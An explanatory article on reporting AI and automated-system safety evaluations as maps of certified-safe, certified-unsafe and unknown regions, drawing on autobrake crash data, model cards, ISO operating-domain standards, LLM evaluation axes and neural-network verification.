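# Reporting where an AI system is safe rather than whether it is safe

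## What a pass/fail verdict leaves out and what a region report contains

A safety evaluation tests a system, analyses it mathematically, or both, to find out whether it behaves acceptably. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes evaluations of an AI model's outputs (can it answer questions about virology protocols correctly?) from evaluations of what people do with the model (do testers plan an attack faster with it than without it?). CSET points out that many of the quantities evaluators measure are only proxies for the risk they care about.

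The evaluator can then report the result as a single pass or fail verdict on the whole system. Another option is a region report, which divides the conditions the system may meet into regions and labels each one certified safe, certified unsafe or unknown. Both forms can be based on the same tests.

One example is pedestrian automatic emergency braking, a feature of most new cars. The system uses a camera, radar or both to detect a pedestrian ahead, warns the driver, and brakes if necessary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared crash rates for identical cars with and without the system. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), the equipped cars had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. The researchers also knew the lighting and speed limit for nearly 650 of the crashes. In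 that subset, the system cut the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light. It made no difference at night on unlit roads, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

So the 27% is correct, but it is a poor guide for someone driving on a dark country road. Later that year, IIHS also began to rate the systems at night. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that, of the 12 vehicles that earned a basic rating or no credit in the dark, eight had earned one of the two top ratings in daylight. Newer cars do better. In night-time tests by the motoring association AAA, cars avoided no impacts in 2019 and 60% of them in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

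### The parts of a region report

The evaluator starts with a safety property, the precise statement that must hold for the system to count as safe. For neural networks the usual form, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) sets out, is an implication:

$$x \in D_{in} \implies f(x) \in D_{out}$$

A property requires the system's output $f(x)$ to lie in a given set whenever the input $x$ lies in another given set. For the braking system, a property might be that if a pedestrian steps into the road at least 20 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph or less, the car stops before touching them. A property that required only that the car brake would be much easier to satisfy.

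The wording of the property also determines which failures count. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) criticizes binary verification results for treating marginally unsafe actions the same as dangerous ones, and *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) warns that frequent low-risk errors can hide rare unacceptable ones in aggregate scores. Dividing the conditions into regions does not separate failures by severity, so an evaluator who cares about severity has to write it into the property.

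The space is the set of all conditions that the report covers, here every combination of speed, lighting, clothing, weather and other factors the evaluator chose to list. A region is a describable part of the space, such as "unlit roads, below 25 mph". How the evaluator draws the regions can greatly affect how much the results differ between them. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports on a model that detects enlarged hearts. When the researchers used a search procedure to find subgroups, the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across them. Subgroups drawn from the recorded metadata showed smaller gaps.

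The labels have a close precedent outside AI, in the analysis of Markov models, which describe a system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. Engineers often do not know those probabilities exactly and want to find which values would make a design acceptable. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this task with a procedure that imitates a six-sided die by flipping two coins of unknown bias. The procedure must produce a "two" with probability at least 3/20. Fair coins meet this requirement with a probability of 1/6, but coins that land heads with probabilities 2/5 and 7/10 give only 1/10. The paper's algorithm covers 95% of the square of all possible biases with rectangles, each marked accepting or rejecting, and leaves a thin band between the two regions unknown.

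That 95% is the classified share, the part of the space labeled safe or unsafe. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) use this share in a stopping rule in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*. The user picks a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and the analysis stops once the unknown remainder takes up at most $1-\eta$ of the total volume.

A report can measure the share by volume or by expected use. Measuring it by expected use requires a deployment profile, which states how often each region will occur in practice. Software engineers call this an operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that they insist on it because two people can run the same program, and one may keep hitting the inputs that make it fail while the other rarely does.

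### Three conditions and one limit

Suppose the braking system is used in daylight (A), on lit roads at night (B) and on unlit roads at night (C). A failure is any time a pedestrian steps out and the car touches them. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, daylight | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| B, lit roads at night | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
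| C, unlit roads at night | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| All | 100% | | 0.98% |

The last column is each region's share of use multiplied by its failure rate, and the total is the sum of that column. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for image classifiers, after dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells.

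Suppose the tolerated failure rate, the highest probability of failure that still counts as safe, is 1%. The system passes with an overall failure rate of 0.98%. But in region C, which covers pedestrians on unlit roads, it fails 15% of the time. C accounts for about three-quarters of all failures but only a twentieth of the use.

If the failure rate in C rises from 15% to 20% and everything else stays the same, the total becomes 0.08 + 0.15 + 1.00 = 1.23%, and the single verdict changes from pass to fail. Without C, the system would still have a failure rate of 0.23/0.95, or 0.24%, on the remaining 95% of its use, about a quarter of the limit. The label on C would stay the same, since 15% and 20% are both far above the limit.

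Changing the deployment profile also changes the total. For a courier who works mostly at night, with 40% of encounters in A, 30% in B and 30% in C, the original system would fail 4.84% of the time. The same effect appears in language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, on two sets of reading questions. It answered 90.9% of the yes/no questions and 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Someone who asks nine yes/no questions for every multiple-choice one would get about 87% right answers, and someone who does the reverse would get about 59%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change lowers the total only from about 89% to 85%. These mixes are hypothetical because the researchers had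 no records of real use, but for any mix, the more a system's performance varies across regions, the less informative its total is without the weights. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a reporting template in which evaluators are asked to explain how their aggregate and subgroup results relate and what weighting they chose.

A region report on the braking system would probably list A as safe, C as unsafe and B as unknown, with a classified share of 85% by use. An evaluator who knew the rates in the table exactly would certify A and B as safe and C as unsafe. In practice, the evaluator estimates the rates from a limited number of tests. B's true rate is exactly at the limit, so a test that wrongly certifies a region as safe at most 5% of the time will almost never certify B as safe.

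A manufacturer could use this to remove C from the operating domain, the conditions under which the system may run. A car buyer comparing two models might still prefer a single grade for each.

A later user of the results may need the breakdown for a purpose the evaluator never considered. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes whoever publishes the source result responsible for keeping the resolution that a declared later claim will need, because different situations can have the same average. For example, nobody can work out the courier's 4.84% from the 0.98% alone.

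### Why a region may be unknown

A region can be unknown because nobody has tested it. The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so for a long time the ratings did not cover reflective clothing. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests of such clothing with three 2023 models at 25 mph. When the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs, much like those on road workers' outfits, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down, whatever the street lighting, even though the Honda had earlier earned the second-highest night rating. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one of the study's trials.

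Only evidence from inside an untested region can show whether the system is safe there. Zhao, Huang and colleagues faced this gap in their grid, where many cells contained no data and so had no known right answer. They chose the answer by a vote among the classifier's own predictions, on the stated assumption that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. This allowed them to compute the sum, but the empty cells remained untested.

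A region can also be undecided, meaning that evaluators have tested it but the evidence does not settle whether the system is safe there. At 95% confidence, fifty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. It takes about 300 clean runs to lower that bound to 1%. When the evaluator works by proof, a region is usually undecided because an approximation was too coarse, and the remedy is a finer, slower calculation. Reynolds makes a similar distinction when he calls a claim unresolved because the relevant evidence is "absent or imprecise".

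A region is mixed when the property holds in one part of it and fails in another. More tests of the same kind will not help, because the region has no single answer, so the evaluator has to split it. "Night" was a mixed region in the 2022 crash data, and splitting it by road lighting showed that the system helped on lit roads but not on unlit ones. One split may not be enough. With 10 lux of light on the crossing, half the recommended level, the Honda slowed by 95% on average for a dummy in white but did not slow for one in a reflective jacket.

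Outsiders often cannot tell an undecided region from a mixed one. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever* (2016) gives both as reasons for the same "inconclusive" output. Junges and colleagues separate them by reserving the word "inconsistent" for mixed regions. They note that one violation shows only that a region is not safe throughout. To show that it is unsafe throughout, the evaluator has to run a second check, on the negated requirement. They also explain that some unknown area nearly always remains because the true boundary between safe and unsafe is usually curved, and rectangles can follow a curve only by becoming ever smaller.

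### What "certified safe" can mean

Three different claims hide behind the same label, and they vary a great deal in strength.

The strongest claim about a region is that every condition in it satisfies the property. One counterexample refutes this claim. If it is true, it stays true however often each condition occurs, and even when someone deliberately searches for a failure.

A weaker claim is that failing conditions fill at most a small fraction of a region's volume. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) certifies regions in this way. Its method draws random inputs from a region and labels the region safe if all of them satisfy the property, unsafe if all violate it, and unknown otherwise. It then splits unknown regions and tests the parts. On one network for aircraft collision avoidance, it found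 2,462 safe regions that together filled 97.47% of the space under study. With the settings used, there is 99.9% confidence that violations make up at most 0.5% of the volume of any safe region. A region certified as safe can therefore still contain violations, and the certificate does not show where they are.

The remaining claim is that the probability of failure in the region stays below the tolerated rate if conditions arise as often as the deployment profile predicts. The figures for A, B and C are claims of this kind.

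The share of the range where a system fails can differ greatly from the share of encounters that end in failure. Suppose a braking system works at every speed from 0 to 50 mph except between 24.9 and 25.1. The failures fill 0.4% of the range, so the system would pass a 0.5% limit by volume. But if drivers set their cruise control to 25 mph and a fifth of all encounters happen at that speed, a fifth of all encounters end in failure. A system can also fail over half of its range and still rarely fail in use, because it hardly ever operates there.

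Zhao recalls a classic case from ordinary software, a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

A certificate of no failure anywhere implies both weaker certificates. A certificate under expected use is only as reliable as its usage profile, including the profile inside the region. The 15% for unlit roads, for example, is an average over headlight settings, clothing and speeds, so it would change if drivers changed their habits.

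### Four practices that supply parts of a region report

Engineers who verify robots and other controllers divide the input space into cells and run a verification tool on each one to get a result for every cell. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does this for aircraft collision avoidance. Model cards are short documents that developers publish alongside a model, giving its intended uses and its test results broken down by group or condition. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes this practice as a reporting standard. Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs a particular task, often one that malicious users could exploit to cause harm. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers for each new input, and these sets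 include the correct answer with a chosen long-run frequency.

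## Describing the conditions: operating domains, intended uses and model cards

To divide a space into regions, an evaluator must first choose the axes, the factors that can vary between situations. Speed and lighting were axes in the braking example. A report can mark a region as unknown only if the evaluator included an axis along which that region differs from the tested ones. Clothing was not an axis in the standard IIHS test, so a "safe" label on lit roads would also have covered pedestrians in reflective strips, for whom some cars did not brake.

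### Operating domains in automated driving

Companies that automate driving have to state where their systems may drive. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system is designed for, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. At levels 3 and 4 the car drives itself only inside this domain, while a level 5 system has no such limits. Level 3 relies on a human to take over when the system alerts them, but a level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

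ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), numbered ISO 34503, sets out how to describe an operating domain. It sorts the domain's attributes into three groups. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The manufacturer then writes statements that include an attribute, exclude it or allow it on a condition. The boundaries have to be objective, so a rule about rain must specify a measurable amount of rainfall, not just "heavy" rain.

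The standard also separates the design domain from the target operational domain, which describes the place where someone wants to run the car. If a company designs a robotaxi for dry roads and deploys it in Seattle, rain is in the target domain but outside the design domain. ISO accepts that no practical design domain will list everything that can happen in the target domain, so it calls for a fallback manoeuvre whenever the car is outside its design domain.

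A design domain on its own describes only where the manufacturer intends the system to operate. The standard doesn't include test procedures, and a manufacturer can list "roundabouts" without having shown that the car handles them. In a region report, the domain would mark the part of the space where the system is allowed to run, and the labels would show how much of that part the evidence supports.

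### Known and unknown hazards

A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, for example when a working camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Engineers call the subject "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. As Ansys' *what is sotif*, an explainer from an engineering-software company, describes it, the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether anyone knows about them. That gives four areas, which correspond roughly to the labels of a region report:

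| Area | Scenarios | Nearest label in a region report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Certified safe |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Certified unsafe |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Unknown |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Unknown |

Engineers try to shrink area 3, the unknown unsafe scenarios. When they discover one, it moves to area 2, the known unsafe scenarios, and if they then fix the system, it moves to area 1, the known safe ones. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the automotive standards body ASAM, the developer must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones.

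That last requirement goes beyond a region report. An evaluator can label a region "unknown" only if they can name it, such as fog at night. Areas 3 and 4 also contain scenarios that nobody has thought of, which don't appear on any axis. A developer can still estimate how often these occur by driving many representative miles and counting the surprises. A region report with a classified share of 95% doesn't give this estimate, because the share counts only the space that the evaluator thought to describe.

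### The fields of a model card

The model card is the best-known way to state the conditions of use for a machine-learning model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one to two pages, in response to cases where users discovered a model's errors only after its release. Commercial face recognition systems failed to detect the face of one such user, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. She and other researchers later showed that these systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

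The card has nine sections. Five of them supply material for a region report:

| Section of the card | What the developer writes | Counterpart in a region report |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Borders of the operating domain |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that may affect performance | Axes of the space |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Part of the safety property |
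| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Evidence for each region |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the test data, further tests needed | Some of the unknown regions, in prose |

The remaining sections describe the model, its training data, its test data and ethical considerations.

An out-of-scope use can be very specific. Mitchell and colleagues give the examples "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" and "for use on black-and-white images only". These limits are advice, and a developer can write them without testing what happens beyond them. So a use listed as out of scope may be one where the model fails, or one that nobody has examined.

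In the section on factors, the developer lists the relevant factors, on which performance could foreseeably depend, and the evaluation factors, for which the card gives results. If the two lists differ, the developer explains why. In the paper's sample card for a model that detects smiles, the relevant factors are gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity, but the evaluation factors are only gender and age. According to the card, this is because of what was available in a public dataset of smiling faces. Readers can therefore identify the six factors without results, which they can't do with most test reports.

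Mitchell and colleagues want results for combinations of factors as well as for each factor alone. Their argument comes from a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court reasoned that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people as factory workers, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were all white and the factory workers were all men. The smile detector showed a milder version of the same problem. Its false discovery rate, the share of reported smiles that are not smiles, was much higher for older men than for any other group.

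Mitchell and colleagues designed the card to inform people who choose between models, and it does that well. To turn it into a region report, a developer would have to add three things. One is control of errors across cells, which are the combinations of factor levels. Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals "when possible", but the more cells a card has, the more likely it is that some intervals miss the true value. With 20 independent 95% confidence intervals, the chance that at least one misses is 64%. A reader who picks the best or worst cell is especially likely to pick one of the misses.

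The card also sets no tolerated failure rate, so it has no labels. If it reports a false negative rate of 8% for one group, each reader must decide whether that is acceptable. Readers also cannot distinguish a cell that has failed from one with too little data to tell. Finally, the card has no rule for combinations that the developer did not test. Someone who wants to use the smile detector on older men in dim light will find a result for older men and a note that lighting may matter. A region report would label this combination "unknown", whatever the neighbouring cells showed.

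A card also depends on the honesty of the person who fills it in. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading results, and recommended outside audits as well. Their second sample card, for a tool that detects toxic comments, shows why a card needs a version number. Version 1 performed poorly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more equally across groups.

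### What published cards contain

Most public model cards are on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The newest study of them, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on the platform in February 2026. The popular ones had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and source code. The researchers measured 31 features but not whether a card states conditions of use, so the study shows only that popular models have more documentation.

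More documentation does not necessarily provide more information about safety. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a card and 75.2% had fields on safety, but the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a card contained. The developer's identity predicted this number much better. The result does not contradict Wu and colleagues, who measured length and links across a far wider range of popularity. Chae and colleagues also found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content. These sections seldom specify how the developer tested the model, which failures occurred or under what conditions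 the model stops behaving safely, so a reader cannot tell where the warnings apply.

The figures are much lower across a broader set of models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an extraction tool on the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found technical limitations for 16.7% of them and an assessment of safety risks for 9.8%. It found limitations for 49% of the models whose pages also named a paper and a dataset, and for 7% of those whose pages named neither. The tool found no intended use for any model, but it probably missed them, because the same run also found no evaluation metrics and none of several other common items, and researchers who read cards directly do find intended uses.

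*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) sampled 100 model cards and found that roughly 60% included out-of-scope uses, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Information about usage appeared under 97 different headings, which makes it hard for software to collect, so automated counts, including the one by Erfan and colleagues, could miss some of it.

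An older study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), analysed 32,111 model cards from October 2022. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Of the descriptions of how to use a model, 8.1% mentioned misuse or out-of-scope use. Most reported results were averages over a whole test set, so few cards had the breakdown by group that was the main idea of the original model card proposal. The share of models with documented limitations looks nearly the same in 2022 and 2026, but the two studies used different methods and selections of models, so they cannot establish a trend.

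Test results that developers and others publish outside model cards also lack context. *Evaluation Cards* audits about 102,000 results from leaderboards, company announcements and other sources. Its template traces each score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the metric, to show which part of a benchmark the score describes. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500.

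In 96.5% of cases, the published record of a score lacked at least one of the few settings needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. For tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, nobody reported the plan or the limits of the evaluation. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, the published results came from only one party. Where several organizations reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Readers of a region report built from such numbers could not tell which version of the system, with which settings, its labels describe.

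### What laws and official guidance require

Model cards are voluntary, but some products must come with a statement of their conditions of use. The instructions for a medical device sold in the European Union must specify its indications, contraindications, intended patients and intended users. Indications are the conditions the device is meant to diagnose or treat, and contraindications are situations in which doctors should not use it because the risk outweighs any benefit. American rules require manufacturers of prescription drugs to list known hazards as contraindications and leave out theoretical ones.

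A medical product's indications and contraindications resemble "certified safe" and "certified unsafe" labels, with a large unlabelled area between them. Doctors may often still use the product in that area, which is called off-label use, and are responsible for judging whether it suits the patient. Most AI products have no equivalent of the doctor, so their developers or operators would have to decide in advance what happens in the unlabelled area.

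Article 13 of the EU AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider's instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could reduce accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also state how the system performs for specific groups of people. These requirements are close to a list of axes and unsafe regions. However, providers do not have to list the conditions they did not test, so a reader may assume that an unmentioned condition is safe.

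Official guidance for evaluators covers the test conditions in more detail. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an undated post that the Canadian government hosts for an international network of AI institutes, advises evaluators to state which deployments and which users a test represents, such as typical users, experts or malicious users. A test might also measure a single attempt, or the result when someone asks the same question in hundreds of ways until the model complies. A model could be safe on a single attempt and unsafe after hundreds, so the number of attempts is an axis too.

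The post recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators from the same network (the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), adds that test conditions should approximate real use as far as is practical and that evaluators should acknowledge what they excluded. An evaluator can follow both documents' recommendations in a paragraph of prose.

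The AAIMES Network warns that full details of successful attacks would amount to a playbook for misuse. A precise description of an unsafe region can also help attackers, because they can learn from it which conditions to create. The network suggests giving sensitive findings to the developer and trusted public bodies, and a general description to the public. A published region report on misuse might therefore use coarser regions than the developer's version.

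A developer can state the conditions in which a model is unsafe, but usually cannot stop people from using it in those conditions if anyone can download its weights. Only 21.2% of the 500 models in Chae and colleagues' study came with an acceptable use policy, a document that lists forbidden uses. About 61% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which grant such broad rights that, in the researchers' view, they leave little legal room to restrict use.

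### Candidate axes for a language model

Language models have no standard list of conditions comparable to ISO 34503. An evaluator could start with the eight axes below. The levels are examples, and the last column shows whether anyone can tell at runtime which level applies.

| Axis | Example levels | Visible during use? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarizing, coding, medical questions, open conversation | Usually, from the request |
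| Difficulty | Work that takes a skilled person a minute, an hour, a day or a week | Only by prediction |
| User | Child, adult layperson, professional, attacker | Partly, from account data |
| Language | English, Hindi, Swahili, a mixture | Yes |
| Tools | None, web search, running code, control of a computer | Yes, the operator sets them |
| Permissions | Reading, drafting, limited changes, any action | Yes, the operator sets them |
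| Safeguards | None, trained refusals, added filters, added account monitoring | Yes, unless someone has disabled them |
| Human oversight | Approval of each action, approval of risky actions, later review, none | Yes, but not how carefully the person checks |

The first four describe what people bring to the system, which the operator can influence but not control. The operator chooses the last four, which makes them easier to handle. For example, a company that never gives the model permission to spend money does not have to test what happens when the model spends it.

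In a November 2026 essay, Zhao argues that reliability belongs to a specified group of users under specified conditions, so a model has no single reliability. Part of the argument is the familiar point about operational profiles, but users also differ in what they require. One person may regard a blunt email as a failure and another may prefer it, so two people who send identical requests can face different failure rates. Different requirements change the safety property and therefore the labels, while a different mix of requests changes only how much each request counts towards the failure rate.

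Zhao also distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. Debug testing looks for faults, so it favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing checks whether a system is reliable enough for its expected use, so it needs cases that represent that use. Many benchmarks are closer to debug testing because they consist of difficult questions chosen to expose weaknesses. Their scores can rank models without showing how often a given customer will see a failure.

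The essay's worked example is a customer-service assistant that answers billing questions. The company would accept a version only if there is 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure, such as wrong advice or the disclosure of private data. Suppose that tests give an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%. The company should not accept the version, because the upper bound is above the limit. But the tests have not shown that the failure rate is too high either, so a region report would list billing conversations as unknown.

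Even a well-specified region contains variation. Zhao cites an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, now an old model, in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If the evaluator tests a cell with only one format, the result may not hold for people who write differently. Adding an axis for format would multiply the number of cells. Zhao prefers instead to sample wordings within each cell in proportion to how often real users write them, which requires data on how users write.

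The user-specific approach has practical limits, several of which Zhao acknowledges. Nobody has yet validated the full method. Small groups of users may produce too little data, privacy rules restrict what a company can record, and attackers change their behaviour in response to defences, so past usage does not predict what they will do. A developer with millions of customers cannot run an acceptance test for each one. It could instead publish results by region and let customers apply their own usage figures, provided they agree with the developer on what counts as a failure.

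### The number of cells

Every added axis multiplies the work. Six axes with four levels each give

$$4^6 = 4{,}096$$

cells, and all eight axes in the table would give 65,536. At roughly 300 clean runs per cell for a 1% limit, six axes would require about 1.2 million runs.

Software testers often avoid this growth by testing pairs of levels. Six axes form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 240. Each run sets a level on every axis, so it covers 15 combinations at once, and about 20 well-chosen runs can cover all 240. This works well for finding bugs in ordinary programs, where one or two settings are often enough to trigger a fault.

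Pairwise testing saves runs but misses many combinations of three or more levels. Six axes have 1,280 combinations of three levels, and one run covers 20 of them, so 20 runs cover at most 400, or less than a third. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files only when it has permission to delete, no human approves its actions and the instructions are in a language it understands poorly. A pairwise test will include any two of these conditions together, but it may never include all three.

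A language model can also respond differently to the same request. A system that fails 5% of the time in some cell will most likely succeed in a single run there. If the evaluator repeats each of the 20 chosen combinations 300 times, the 6,000 runs can certify at most 20 cells. The other 4,076 remain unknown, so the classified share is about 0.5% by volume. The evaluator could calculate results for the rest by assuming that each axis has a separate effect, but these would be predictions that depend on that assumption. Pairwise testing is therefore sound for debug testing but a poor basis for certificates.

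Narrowing the operating domain reduces the amount of testing more. Suppose the six axes are task, difficulty, user, language, tools and human oversight. A company that uses the model for one task, in two of the four languages, with fixed tools and fixed oversight, has only $1 \times 4 \times 4 \times 2 \times 1 \times 1 = 32$ cells left. At 300 runs per cell, the total is 9,600, which is feasible with automated testing. The certificates would be of little use to a company with a different setup. This is one reason the operator of a specific product is often better placed to produce a region report than the developer of a general model.

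The evaluator can also merge levels that seem alike, such as several closely related languages. Each merger reduces the number of cells but raises the risk that a region is mixed.

### Choosing axes that someone can observe

A label can guide a decision during use only if someone can tell which region the system is in. For this purpose, ISO 34503 defines a current operational domain, the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, but it does not cover how the car should monitor them. A car can measure rain with a sensor, but black ice is harder to detect, so it is easier to specify a domain that excludes ice than to keep the car within it.

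It can be hard to specify where a language model is safe when its safety depends on who is using it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot gives harmful advice in 0.2% of conversations with adults and 3% of conversations with children, and that the tolerated failure rate is 1%. An operator who can tell the two groups apart can serve adults and exclude children. Otherwise, both groups fall into a single region. If children make up 10% of users, the region's failure rate is 0.48% and the chatbot passes, although the rate for children is still 3%. If they make up 40%, the combined rate is 1.32% and the chatbot fails. To protect children in either case, the operator would have to treat the whole region as unsafe for everyone.

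Some axes are hard to observe for legal or ethical reasons. The smile detector's results by age and gender relied on people judging those characteristics from the faces in the test photos. An app that applied different rules to different groups would have to judge each user in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues advise consulting privacy and legal experts on which characteristics a developer may responsibly infer. Results for such groups still help a developer decide whether to release the model at all.

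Users can also lie about a condition that a certificate depends on. Anyone can tell a chatbot that they are a nurse, so a certificate that covers only use by nurses is of little use if the system accepts their word. The evaluator can replace that condition with one that the operator can check, such as having a verified hospital account, and run the tests on conversations from those accounts. The resulting certificate covers everyone who passes the check, including people who should not have passed.

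## Proving a region safe: formal verification in robotics and control

When the axes of a region report are physical quantities such as speed or altitude, a region is a range of values for each quantity. An evaluator can sometimes prove from the equations that define a system that it is safe at every point in the region, without running it. This is called formal verification. In AI, engineers have applied it mostly to neural networks, including those that control aircraft, robots and other machines.

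### The yes/no question

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region and a safety property, and looks for an input in the region that violates the property. It returns a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or no answer because it ran out of time or precision.

The following small network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1:

$$y = 0.6 - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

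Its one hidden neuron adds the inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0, a step called a ReLU that is very common in larger networks too. The network counts as safe when $y$ is at least 0. A verifier checking the whole square of possible inputs would report "unsafe" and return a counterexample such as (1, 1), where $y = -0.4$. But $y$ is negative only where the inputs add up to more than 1.6, which is a triangle in one corner with an area of $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$, so the network is safe on the other 92% of the square.

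Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, object that such an answer gives no way to rank two networks that both have a counterexample, even if one fails in a tiny part of the input space and the other almost everywhere. Their example network also takes two inputs between 0 and 1, and fails at 8,951 of the 10,201 points on a fine grid, or 87.7%. A verifier would give the same answer for it as for the network above.

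### Bounding the output and splitting the region

To map where a system is safe, the evaluator can calculate lower and upper bounds on the output over a whole region. If the lower bound is at least 0, the whole region is safe. If the upper bound is below 0, the whole region is unsafe. Otherwise, the region's status is unknown for now, and the evaluator splits it and calculates bounds for each part.

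For the full square, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lies between −1 and 1, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and $y$ lies between −0.4 and 0.6. These bounds straddle 0, so the evaluator halves both sides to get four smaller squares. In the lower left one, the inputs add up to at most 1, so the neuron stays at 0 and $y$ is always 0.6. In the upper left and lower right ones, the sum is at most 1.5, so $y$ is at least 0.1. These three squares are safe. The bounds for the upper right square still straddle 0, so the evaluator splits it again.

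| Side of the smallest squares | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 81.25% | 0% | 18.75% |
| 0.125 | 84.4% | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| True shares | 92% | 8% | 0% |

The evaluator checks only 21 squares, because it doesn't recheck any part of a square it has already labeled. A uniform grid with the same resolution would have 64. The unknown 10.9% consists of seven small squares, each crossed by the line between safe and unsafe.

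### What over-approximation costs

The bounds in this example were exact, which is rare. A second network calculates the same $y$ for every input in the square, but with two hidden neurons:

$$y = 1.6 - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

In the lower left square, each neuron's output can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic subtracts both ranges from 1.6 and gives a range of −0.4 to 1.6 for $y$, although $y$ is 0.6 throughout the square. When one neuron's output rises in this square, the other's falls by the same amount, but interval arithmetic treats the two as independent. Engineers call the result an over-approximation because it allows for combinations of outputs that can never occur.

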